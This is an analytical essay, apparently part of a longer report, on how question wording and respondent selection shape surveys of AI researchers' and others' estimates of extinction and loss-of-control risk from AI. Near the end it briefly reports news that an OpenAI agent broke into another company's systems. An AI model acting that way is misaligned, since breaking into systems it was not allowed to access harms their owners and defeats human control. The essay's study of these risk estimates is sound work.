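Despite disagreement about the size of the risk, there is agreement on one precaution. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), in a biotechnology trade publication, reports that a joint appeal was released late in the evening of 3 June. Its signatories want US law to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and of the equipment for making it, and to require records that would let investigators trace an order.

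More than a hundred people signed, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. The signatories also included biologists such as the Nobel laureate David Baker, and executives of companies that sell synthetic DNA. Sayash Kapoor signed too. He is a Princeton researcher known for scepticism about claims made for AI, and he co-wrote Reuel and colleagues' critical review.

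The letter isn't a survey, because signatories endorsed a text without giving their own estimates and nobody knows how many people declined to sign. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), which includes the letter's full wording, was published by the Foundation for American Innovation, which helped organise the letter. It calls the evidence about present threats "genuinely mixed" and states that the case for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI. A signature therefore shows support for screening, but little about how dangerous the signatory thinks chatbots are.

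### Where AI researchers and biologists part

Members of both professions accept that AI could lower the knowledge barriers that have made biological weapons hard to obtain. Some in each profession think the current evidence is too weak to support confident claims, and some want safeguards in place before the evidence improves.

It is hard to say how far AI researchers and biologists disagree about the size of the risk, because none of these surveys asked both groups the same question. AI researchers said how much concern a broad scenario deserved over thirty years, while biologists estimated the chance of an epidemic in a single year. Their answers, 73% and 0.3%, are compatible, because a biologist who puts the chance of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year may well consider that an extreme concern.

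The clearer disagreement is over what counts as evidence. AI researchers usually measure progress by test results and give them a lot of weight, while many biologists and weapons specialists want to know what people can do in a laboratory. The forecasts don't give either side much reason for confidence. Biology experts underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a written test. Virologists then overestimated how many novices would succeed at laboratory work, with or without AI, and did so by more than any other group.

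## How the wording of a question changes the answer

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording or format of a question rather than its subject. It can make people who agree completely look divided. AI researchers and biologists were asked such different questions about biological weapons that it is impossible to tell how much they disagree.

The most reliable way to measure the effect of wording is to split respondents at random and give each group a different version of the question. Any difference too large to be due to chance must come from the wording. AI Impacts does this for several topics in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), because earlier rounds showed that answers were sensitive to framing. Comparing two separate surveys is a much weaker test, since their respondents and dates differ too.

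### One researcher in two surveys

A computer vision researcher might worry most about misinformation and also think there is a 5% chance that advanced AI will eventually lead to something as bad as human extinction.

A researcher could answer two surveys truthfully, without changing her mind, and be counted as worried about extreme outcomes in only one of them. Suppose the University College London team asks for her one main worry and she writes "fake videos". The coders file this under misinformation, so she isn't among the 3% who named existential risk. In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), she gives "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of 5%, which puts her among the 58% of respondents who gave them at least 5%.

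If both samples represented the same field, more than half of AI researchers would see at least a 5% chance of disaster but name something else as their main worry. The samples differ, so this is only a rough estimate, but it shows that the 3% and 58% figures don't contradict each other.

The cut-off also matters. Our researcher counts towards the 58%, but not towards the 38% who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. A journalist could accurately report any of the three figures.

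### ESPAI's questions about extinction

The 58% and the 38% come from a question that nearly every ESPAI respondent answered. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) gives its full text. Respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100 percentage points among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, ranging from "extremely good", with rapid growth in human flourishing as the example, to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

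Sorting researchers into optimists and pessimists hides that many gave some probability to both extremes. Grace and colleagues report that 68% of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

AI Impacts also asked each respondent one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. The first was about "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The second replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third added "within the next 100 years" to the first.

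| What respondents judged in 2023 | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The median estimate was 10% for extinction caused by losing control of AI and 5% for extinction caused by AI advances in general. The higher figure looks odd, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all of them together. But the medians exaggerate the difference between the two groups' answers. People favour round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of respondents answer 10% or more. That share was 51% in the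 group asked about losing control and 47% in the other group, a gap small enough to be chance.

The same clustering can hide real changes in opinion. The median probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But AI Impacts found that the share who gave them at least a 50% chance rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. Between 2022 and 2023, the share who gave them at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%.

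AI Impacts argues that the finding of a median risk estimate of at least 5% is robust because it holds for all four questions. People who put the risk at 5% within a century should put it at 5% or more with no time limit. AI Impacts also points out that half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation before they saw any mention of extinction. Comparing the two halves would show whether question order mattered.

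This is good evidence that small changes of wording don't produce the 5%. But it can't rule out an effect from something all four questions share, such as mentioning extinction or asking for a percentage.

### Do the questions assume too much?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist, which not every AI researcher takes for granted. Dietterich thinks almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

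Dietterich is right that the long-run question assumes HLMI will exist, so its 5% is a conditional probability. Someone who thinks HLMI has an 80% chance of ever existing, and a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome if it does, sees a 4% risk from it overall. The correction is large only for people who doubt that HLMI will ever arrive. The assumption can't account for the results, because the three direct questions don't mention HLMI and the answers to them were as high or higher.

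Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. He complained that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how or when it would happen, or what the AI could do. One version of the question did name a cause and another a deadline, but about half of respondents saw neither. The named cause, "inability to control", is also vague, so two respondents could both answer 5% while one imagined an escaped military system and the other a slow loss of influence over the economy.

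Katja Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should find out. That is a fair defence of asking the question, but it doesn't answer Dietterich's wider objection that most respondents probably weren't doing a careful risk analysis and that nobody asked them to justify their predictions. AI Impacts partly agrees with him. It calls the forecasts rough estimates and thinks they often warrant more dedicated analysis rather than action based on the exact numbers.

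Some critics also suspect that money influenced the wording, because AI Impacts has received funding from backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Grace answers that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there was little reason to please anyone. The suspicion is hard to test, but the wording is public, so readers can judge it for themselves.

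Other surveys include much stronger conditions in their questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the opinions of an audience at Harvard on existential risk from advanced AI "developed unimpeded". The median was 50% before the event and 70% afterwards. ESPAI respondents could allow for regulation and safety research in their estimates, whereas "unimpeded" suggests that nobody intervenes. The audience had also chosen to attend an event about existential risk. Comparing the audience's initial 50% with ESPAI's 5% would therefore reveal very little about how experts and the public differ.

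### Two dates for the same machines

AI Impacts used two formats to ask when HLMI would be feasible. Half of the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and said how many years it would take to reach each. The others received three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave a probability for each.

When Grace and colleagues asked respondents in 2023 how many years it would take to reach given probabilities of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the forecast for a 50% chance was 17 years, or 2040. When they instead fixed the years and asked for the probability of HLMI by then, the forecast for a 50% chance was 34 years, or 2057. The well-known forecast of 2047 combines the two groups. Fixed years also led to later forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

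One plausible explanation is that some respondents who see 10, 20 and 50 years listed assume the probability should rise gradually across them, and so leave plenty of it for the last.

The gap between forecasts for tasks and occupations is much wider. The HLMI question is about tasks, but AI Impacts asked other respondents about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than humans. In the combined forecasts, the chance reached 50% by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do all tasks should be able to do all or nearly all occupations. The difference has exceeded sixty years in every round for which Grace and colleagues report results.

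They don't know why. The questions differed in other ways, which might have contributed:

- Only the HLMI question came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- Before the question about all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to think of a job that would be among the last to go.

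People who have just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for automation than people who think about tasks in the abstract. It's less clear which group is mistaken. Thinking of a specific job may remind people of real obstacles, or it may distract them from how general the technology is.

The expected date can explain researchers' fairly low concern about economic powerlessness only if they had 2116 in mind rather than 2047.

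### Percentages and odds

The largest known framing effect in this field comes from a study of college graduates, not AI researchers. In the study, published in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the graduates to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. When the institute asked for a percentage, the median answer was 2%.

In a follow-up, the institute first showed people the odds of other events, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to answer by completing the phrase "1 in X". This time the median was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that a similar effect might apply to their own respondents, though expertise may make them less susceptible.

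Critics of ESPAI see this sensitivity to wording as a serious problem for its 5% estimate of extinction risk. Most percentages people see in everyday life are between 1 and 99. Someone who considers extinction "very unlikely but not impossible" may therefore answer 5% when asked for a percentage, but one in a million when the question includes examples such as lightning strikes.

AI Impacts thinks that difficulty expressing very small probabilities is unlikely to be a big issue. Someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, and it's hard to see how they would get to 5. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and those answers can't all be attempts to express a tiny number. People who had thought a lot about the social impacts of very advanced AI also gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of people who hadn't.

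The point about whole numbers addresses rounding errors, but it works less well for respondents who have no number in mind, only a feeling that the event is improbable, and who pick a percentage that sounds low. The argument based on people who have thought more about AI is also weaker than it seems, because worry about AI may have led them to think about it.

However, a list that includes lightning and the presidency encourages people to give tiny answers, just as a percentage scale encourages them to give larger ones. The institute also added the examples at the same time as it changed the format, so nobody can tell which change mattered more. AI Impacts could measure the effect on researchers by giving the odds version to a random half of its respondents. Until someone does, the 5% is decent evidence that many AI researchers take the possibility seriously, but a poor guide to its size.

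Experienced forecasters may be less affected by a question's wording. In Parry and colleagues' survey on human-caused outbreaks, a quarter of forecasters gave estimates of 0.005% or lower, so a percentage scale didn't stop them from using very small numbers.

Asking people to divide points among boxes could itself affect their answers. A person with no opinion might spread 100 points evenly over five boxes, giving the worst one 20%. The Delphi study's averages for its most likely catastrophes were close to that, at about 21%. Its experts didn't simply spread their points evenly, since that would have produced an average severity of 3, and these risks scored 3.49. But a partial pull toward an even split would have raised the estimates for the rarest and worst outcomes. ESPAI's long-run question also has five boxes, but its median of 5% is far below an even split, and the direct questions without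 boxes produced answers at least as high.

### Five, twenty or thirty years

Surveys have used very different periods for risks that readers would call near-term. The Delphi experts looked about five years ahead, to 2030. TechEmergence asked about the next 20 years, as did Pew's question on whether AI would be good for the United States. ESPAI respondents rated a list of scenarios for the next 30 years.

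Suppose an accident has a 1% chance of happening each year. The chance of at least one is about 5% over five years, 18% over twenty and 26% over thirty. Two experts who agree about this risk could therefore report figures that differ by a factor of five if one is asked about the next five years and the other about the next thirty.

For AI, asking about a longer period also changes which risks rank highest. A market crash like the one in 2010 could happen with today's technology, so it is relevant over any of these periods. Near-full automation barely matters in a five-year forecast but could dominate a thirty-year one. A thirty-year ranking is therefore a poor guide to which risks researchers would have ranked first for the next five years.

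People don't always pay much attention to the deadline in a question. ESPAI's median probability for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5% both with a 100-year limit and with no limit. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% was six percentage points lower with the limit, so the deadline may have had some effect. Another explanation for the equal medians is that most respondents expect any such disaster to come within a century or never.

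ESPAI also has two questions about whether AI will be able to explain its choices truthfully. The median answer was "unlikely" (10–40%) for 2028 and "even chance" for 2043. But the 2028 question was about typical leading systems, and the 2043 question was about "at least some" of them. The second condition is easier to meet in any year, so the difference between the answers can't be due only to the extra fifteen years.

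### Bundles and examples in brackets

A survey item that covers several dangers is at least as likely to come true as any one of them. The probability of a combined category, such as the Delphi study's category for weapons and cyberattacks, is therefore only an upper limit on the probability of each danger in it.

An example in brackets, as in ESPAI's "powerful tools (e.g. engineered viruses)", can raise or lower respondents' ratings. Some respondents will rate every dangerous tool they can think of, while others will rate only engineered viruses. A frightening example may also raise concern about the whole item, as "human extinction" might when it is the example given for extremely bad outcomes.

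Adding an example about bias to AI Impacts' definition of safety research had no effect, but the definition already had four other examples, and a lone example probably has more influence. A survey team could measure this by showing one group "powerful tools", another "engineered viruses" and a third the full phrase. If the ratings for the full phrase matched those for viruses alone, ESPAI's 73% would be much better evidence about biological weapons.

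### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute gave LEAP's panelists descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. This is different from asking how likely each scenario was. The average expert's answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress.

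The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics objected that a share of votes is not a probability. Two experts with very different beliefs about AI could give the same answer. One might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect a quarter of the panel to overrate it, so she would answer 25% for the rapid scenario. Another might see a 25% chance of rapid progress and expect the whole panel to vote for that scenario if it happened, and nobody to if it didn't. He could also answer 25%, the average of those two votes weighted by their probabilities.

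The institute defended the design, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but the panel's vote will provide a definite result to score the forecasts against. It accepted the criticism of its summary, though, and by early December 2025 it had corrected the report to say that experts expect 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction does not fix the data, because some people probably misread the question, and at least one superforecaster later admitted to doing so.

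Critics also thought the slow scenario was too ambitious. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. Respondents who expected less progress still had to pick one of the three scenarios. The institute replied that "best match" covers slower outcomes too, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened.

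*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a later survey with similar scenarios, did ask for each person's own probabilities. The average economist gave moderate or rapid progress a combined probability of 61.4%. The average AI expert gave 16% to rapid progress and 38% to slow progress, both more cautious than LEAP's 23% and 28%. We would expect this difference if LEAP's experts allowed for some colleagues choosing "rapid" whatever happened, but the two surveys also had different respondents, so wording may explain only part of it.

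LEAP's forecasts of catastrophe are less prone to this problem, because panelists made a separate forecast for each scenario and didn't have to predict how anyone would vote.

### Which comparisons are sound

Comparisons over time are the most reliable, provided that the survey team repeats its wording. Between 2022 and 2023, ESPAI's date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, and its date for automating all occupations moved from 2164 to 2116. On both questions, researchers had come to expect such machines sooner. But between 2016 and 2022, the date for HLMI moved one year earlier while the date for occupations moved 28 years later, so the direction of change in that period depends on the question.

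Comparisons between groups that answered the same question in the same format are also sound. These include comparisons among LEAP's experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and between the researchers and British adults who chose harms from the same list. Differences between such groups can still come from who agreed to take part, but not from the wording.

When surveys word their questions differently, it is usually safer to compare their rankings than their percentages. False information ranked first in both ESPAI and the London team's survey, at 86% and 77%. The difference between those percentages doesn't show that one group was more worried, because one survey asked respondents to rate the risks and the other asked them to tick boxes.

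Probabilities from different surveys can be compared only if the event, the deadline and any conditions match, or if one event clearly includes the other. On that basis, the Delphi study's 21% and LEAP's rough 16% are inconsistent, which is a reason to distrust at least one of them. ESPAI's 5% for an extremely bad long-run outcome doesn't conflict with the Delphi study's 21% for a catastrophe by 2030, because the ESPAI question is about something like extinction, while the Delphi experts could count a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe.

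## How the choice of respondents changes the result

A survey with well-worded questions can still mislead if its respondents don't represent the group readers have in mind. The survey team may invite a different group, or invite the right one and hear back mostly from people with particular views.

### How many people answered

In the main surveys of AI researchers and AI risk experts, the response rate (the share of invited people who took part) was 20% or less.

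| Survey | Invited | Took part | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| ESPAI 2022 | About 4,300 | 738 | 17% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 2,652 | 524 | 20% |
| Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022 | 6,323 (whole target group) | 327 | 5% |
| University College London, 2024 | 99,516 | 4,260 in the final analysis | 4% |
| Delphi study, 2025 | 826 by routes the team could track | 163 | 20% |

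The 2023 ESPAI invitation count excludes 1,607 emails from Grace and colleagues that failed to arrive. The 2022 count is an estimate based on the response rate.

The teams also calculated response rates differently. AI Impacts counts anyone who answered at least one question, while the London team's official 7.6% counts everyone who started. AI Impacts' 2023 rate would be about 18% by the London team's method. If only people who finished are counted, the rates are 14% for ESPAI and 5% for the London survey. O'Donovan and colleagues then dropped the fifth of finished surveys whose respondents had not clicked "yes" on the consent form.

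Low response rates are normal for surveys like these, but that doesn't make the answers representative. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

### The worst case

Non-response bias arises when people who take part in a survey hold different views from those who don't. For example, if AI Impacts invited 100 researchers and 15 answered, a result of 38% would mean that about six people gave an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at least a 10% chance. Because the views of the other 85 are unknown, the true share among all 100 could be anywhere from 6%, if none of them agree with the six, to 91%, if they all do.

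This range depends on the response rate, so a bigger sample with the same response rate wouldn't narrow it. With 2,704 answers to the question, chance alone would shift the 38% by only about two percentage points either way. If 70% of those invited had answered, with the same 38% result, the range would be 27% to 57%. For the London survey's finding that 3.4% named existential risk as their main worry, the range is about 0.1% to 96%.

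News reports and debates often present the views of a survey's respondents as those of AI researchers in general. In the 2022 ESPAI, 17% of those invited responded, and about half of them saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. This became the source of a claim that half of AI researchers hold that view.

The extremes of the range are implausible because they require everyone who didn't respond to have the same opinion. It is more useful to ask how much more likely than others worried researchers would have to be to respond to produce a given result. Suppose 235 out of 1,000 researchers are worried, and 24% of them respond, compared with 12% of the others. The team would get about 56 worried responses and 92 unworried ones, and would report that 38% of researchers are worried when the true figure is 23.5%.

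| Worried researchers' likelihood of answering, compared with others | True share, if 38% of respondents are worried |
|---|---|
| The same | 38% |
| 1.5 times as high | 29% |
| Twice as high | 23% |
| Three times as high | 17% |

The bias could also run the other way. If unworried researchers were 1.5 times as likely to answer, the true share would be 48%.

Claims about a majority are more sensitive to who responds. In the 2023 ESPAI, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If researchers with that view were 1.4 times as likely as others to respond, they would make up only about half of those invited. That would still be a lot of researchers, but it would no longer be accurate to say that "most AI researchers" hold this view.

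### The critics' case

A commenter called lilly criticized ESPAI's sampling in a reply to *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), which announced the 2023 results. lilly argued that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about the risks, and that those researchers may not have opened the survey and would have answered it differently.

In the discussion under the AI Impacts post, lilly pointed out that the medical journal *JAMA* asks for response rates above 60%, and *BMJ* for rates above 65%. lilly added that the low rates of other expert surveys are a poor defence, because many of those surveys may not be very useful either. lilly suggested inviting 4,000 randomly chosen researchers and offering each $100, to get a higher response rate for less money.

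Grace replied that the invitation hadn't been specific about the topic, and that offering $100 the year before had, if anything, lowered the response rate. She also asked why lilly believed that many researchers were unconcerned, and why the source of that belief was less biased than the survey. lilly's impression came from conversations with two computer science professors, which are much weaker evidence than 2,778 replies. But lilly's doubts about the survey don't depend on that impression.

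Another commenter tried to estimate the size of the bias. Response rates differed between groups, such as academics and company researchers, by a factor of about 1.5 at most. The commenter expected differences by opinion to be no larger, so a reported 40% might really be 30% or 50%. A threefold difference seemed implausible for a survey described as being about progress in AI. This estimate is a guess, but it's a better guide than the range of 6% to 91%.

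### ESPAI's checks

AI Impacts has several kinds of evidence that the bias is small, and some are much stronger than others.

The $50 payment gave people a reason to take part unrelated to their views on AI. AI Impacts also announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders, which should have brought in some people with little interest in the subject.

The invitation didn't mention risk, but it linked to earlier rounds and gave some of the team's names and affiliations, which could reveal the subject. In 2022, Grace tried different combinations of logos and affiliations, including those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for warning that AI could cause human extinction. According to AI Impacts, all the combinations of logos had response rates of 8–9% before further reminders. Grace changed other parts of the emails at the same time and doesn't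 consider this a careful experiment.

Few people can have left the 2023 survey because of its questions about extinction. Of the 3,270 people who opened it, 492 left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages before they had to answer a question, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

To see what kinds of people were missing, the team looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. With a few exceptions, groups had responded at similar rates. This check can't detect differences of opinion within a group, such as whether respondents were more worried about AI than nonrespondents of the same age, sex, country and university.

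AI Impacts uses the 10.3% of respondents who said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines as a rough upper limit on the share who work on AI safety professionally. Even if all of them had given extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, removing them would only lower the share of respondents who did so from 38% to about 31%.

People who worry about AI without specialising in it could still have biased the results. Grace and colleagues counted 1,113 respondents, about 40%, who had thought about these impacts "a lot" or "a great deal".

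The best check for selection bias is to look only at respondents who had thought about AI's impacts "a little" or "very little", since they are unlikely to have joined the survey out of interest in the subject. Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Those who had thought a lot gave a median of 9%.

Grace and colleagues also report a much larger gap that can't be right. In one table, 71% of people who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. These two groups would include nearly all the respondents who gave at least 10%, leaving almost none among the roughly 1,000 people who had thought "a moderate amount". If 71% of the people who had thought more answered above 10%, their median would also be above 10%, but another table gives it as 5%, so at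 least one of the tables must contain an error.

Some researchers refuse to take part because of their opinions, as Thomas Dietterich did after reading the questions. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take part a link where they could explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. If 10% of all those who don't respond had motives like these and none of them saw a 10% risk, while the rest were like the respondents, the true share of researchers who see that risk would be 35% instead of 38%.

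Other teams' results also suggest that ESPAI's respondents weren't unusual. In a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors by the Generation Lab, a polling company, 72% were optimistic about where AI will end up and 17% were pessimistic. In ESPAI that year, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad. But Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey drew on the same two conferences as the early ESPAI rounds, so its lower median for an extremely bad outcome (2%, compared with ESPAI's 5%) may be due to differences in who replied.

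This evidence makes it very unlikely that a greater willingness to respond among worried researchers explains ESPAI's results. Figures such as the 38% could still be off by several percentage points, perhaps ten. AI Impacts acknowledges that it could do more, for example by paying some people much more than $50 and measuring the effect.

AI Impacts in turn criticizes the London survey for its 4% response rate and for apparently not reporting any efforts to reduce or measure non-response bias. This is fair, since O'Donovan and colleagues assume there was some self-selection but don't estimate how much. AI Impacts also says the team wasn't transparent about how it chose its population. This is less convincing, because the team describes which categories of papers it searched and drew authors from them at random.

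### Region, gender and employer

A group's low response rate distorts a result only if its members answer differently from other groups. The table shows the groups least likely to take part in the 2023 ESPAI.

| Group | How often they took part | How their answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| Company researchers | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Median extinction risk of 5%, the same as academics |
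| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Less extreme expectations, both good and bad |
| Researchers with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely as average | 59% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% overall |
| Researchers in Asia | 84% as likely as average | Those who had studied there as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier and gave a median extinction risk of 10%, not 5% |

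The shortage of company researchers and well-known scientists among respondents hardly affects the extinction estimates, because their answers were very similar to everyone else's. Women were only about one in ten of the researchers invited, so the shortage of women can't have changed the totals much. The shortage of researchers in Asia probably made the field look slightly less worried than it is.

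Experience made a modest difference. Of respondents who had worked in their field for at least 20 years, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents.

In the London survey, company researchers were slightly more likely than university researchers to name hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%) as concerns. Almost no company researchers named AI's environmental impact, compared with 2% at universities. Company researchers were also more likely to think the public worries too much about the risks of AI.

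These gaps are too small to change the overall results much. Even if company researchers had made up half of the sample, the share who mentioned hype would have been about 5.5% instead of 5.1%. Language may matter more, because the survey was only in English and few respondents worked in China, one of the two leading countries in AI.

### Similar questions, very different people

Differences within the field are tiny compared with the differences between groups recruited in other ways.

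| Group | Date | What they judged | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | The same | 3% |
| 1,321 ESPAI respondents | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, with no deadline | 5% |
| 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |
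| 89 people at a Harvard book talk | March 2026 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment if companies are largely unimpeded | 40–60% |
| National security practitioners | April to July 2026 | AI operates outside human control within ten years | 33% |

Only the first two rows have the same question and date. They come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament. The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters' median, and wording can't explain the gap. Specialists in nuclear and biological risks gave 2%, and 15 experts on existential risk in general gave 4.75%. The expert groups were small, so the plausible range for the AI experts' median runs from about 0.5% to 10%.

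The people who study extinction risks gave the highest estimates in the tournament. They may know more about the dangers, or they may have chosen the field because they already thought the dangers were great. The tournament's results can't distinguish between these explanations. Superforecasters don't always give lower estimates than experts, since they thought LEAP's smaller AI disaster was more likely than the experts did.

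#### The summit

The Summit on Existential Security is a small event for leaders in the field of existential risk, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. Its organisers surveyed attendees beforehand and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. The middle half of the estimates ran from 14% to 50%, and the lowest was 5%, the same as the median estimate among AI researchers in ESPAI.

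High estimates are unsurprising from people who work to prevent extinction, because those who think it very unlikely seldom choose that career. The organisers acknowledge this selection effect. One critic also objected that the guests came largely from a single intellectual circle, and that widely read papers circulated for the event had argued for some of the priorities in the survey. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the papers. The 25% estimate covers extinction from any cause, including nuclear war, not just AI.

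The survey is a reasonable guide to what this community believes. It is misleading only if someone presents it as the view of "AI experts" in general.

#### The Harvard audience

The Harvard event was a talk by Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares and the moderator, Greg Kestin, report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey before and after the talk. Of these respondents, a quarter worked in science outside universities, another quarter in other fields, and 15% were retired.

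Before Soares spoke, 57% of the 89 respondents put the risk at 40% or more. The title of the talk had probably strongly influenced who attended. Respondents who already knew the arguments well didn't start with clearly different estimates from those who had barely heard of them.

Afterwards, 60% of those who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Ten people are too few to show how experts react, but the result for newcomers suggests that a survey may raise their estimates if it explains a risk before asking about it.

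#### National security practitioners

Of the 111 people in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, 87% had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. More than 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some form. These respondents are much closer to government decisions than the average researcher who publishes at AI conferences.

The practitioners' median of 33% is for AI operating outside human control, which need not kill anyone. Their answers also varied widely, with the middle half running from 15% to 75%. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked about a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050, one in four gave a probability of at least 10%. In ESPAI, 41% gave at least 10% to extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years. The practitioners were asked about a much shorter period, so their smaller share doesn't show that they are less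 worried, but the 33% doesn't show that they are more worried either.

The foreword to their results says the sample size was meant to ensure that the group was "not overly biased in either direction". A larger sample can't ensure this, because inviting more people from the same networks reduces random error but doesn't remove any outlook they share.

Mauro quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying that the survey closed just before news came out that an AI agent from OpenAI had broken into another company's systems. The same people might well have given higher estimates a month later.

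### Why signatures are not a sample

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Later surveys measured agreement with the same sentence among people who hadn't volunteered to sign it. 70% of American voters surveyed in July 2023 agreed, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024 and 93% of respondents at the Harvard book talk in 2026, before the event began. Opinions may have changed over that time, but the wording was identical, so most of the difference probably comes from who answered.

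Agreement among the signatories is 100% because people who disagree don't sign. Like the letter on DNA screening, the statement has no response rate. Someone who didn't sign may have disagreed, disliked one phrase, worried about an employer's reaction or never heard of the statement.

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies signed a letter warning that AI development could outpace our ability to understand or control it. The share who signed would be about a third if 3,000 people could have signed, but about one in twenty if 20,000 could have. The letter is good evidence that at least 1,000 insiders were willing to express this concern publicly, which an anonymous survey can't show. Finding out what share of their colleagues agree would require surveying a random sample of them.

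## Near-term risks compared with superintelligence

Journalists and campaigners tend to draw one of two opposite conclusions from these surveys. Some conclude that AI researchers care about present harms and not about superintelligence. The University College London team encouraged this view in its article for Responsible AI UK by asking in the headline whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat and answering "Our survey suggests not". Others conclude that AI researchers fear extinction, usually based on the 5% median in ESPAI.

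Answers from people who were asked about both kinds of risk are the best test, and they don't support either conclusion.

### Two worries in the same people

In 2023, AI Impacts showed a random half of ESPAI respondents a list of eleven scenarios and asked nearly all respondents about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Of those who saw the list, 86% considered false information at least a substantial concern. Of all respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad long-run outcome at least a 5% chance, and the share should be about the same among those who saw the list. The two shares add up to 144%, so at least about 44% of this group must have held both views. If the two answers were unrelated, about 50% would have held both.

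The two scenarios about AI systems with badly set or wrong goals ranked seventh and tenth on that list, behind false information (first) and engineered viruses (fifth). Still, more than 30% of respondents considered each of these two scenarios at least a substantial concern.

The Delphi experts thought AI whose goals conflict with human goals was more likely than false information to cause a catastrophe by 2030, but they expected false information to do more harm on average. A researcher can therefore worry more about deepfakes in general and still think misaligned AI is more likely to cause a disaster.

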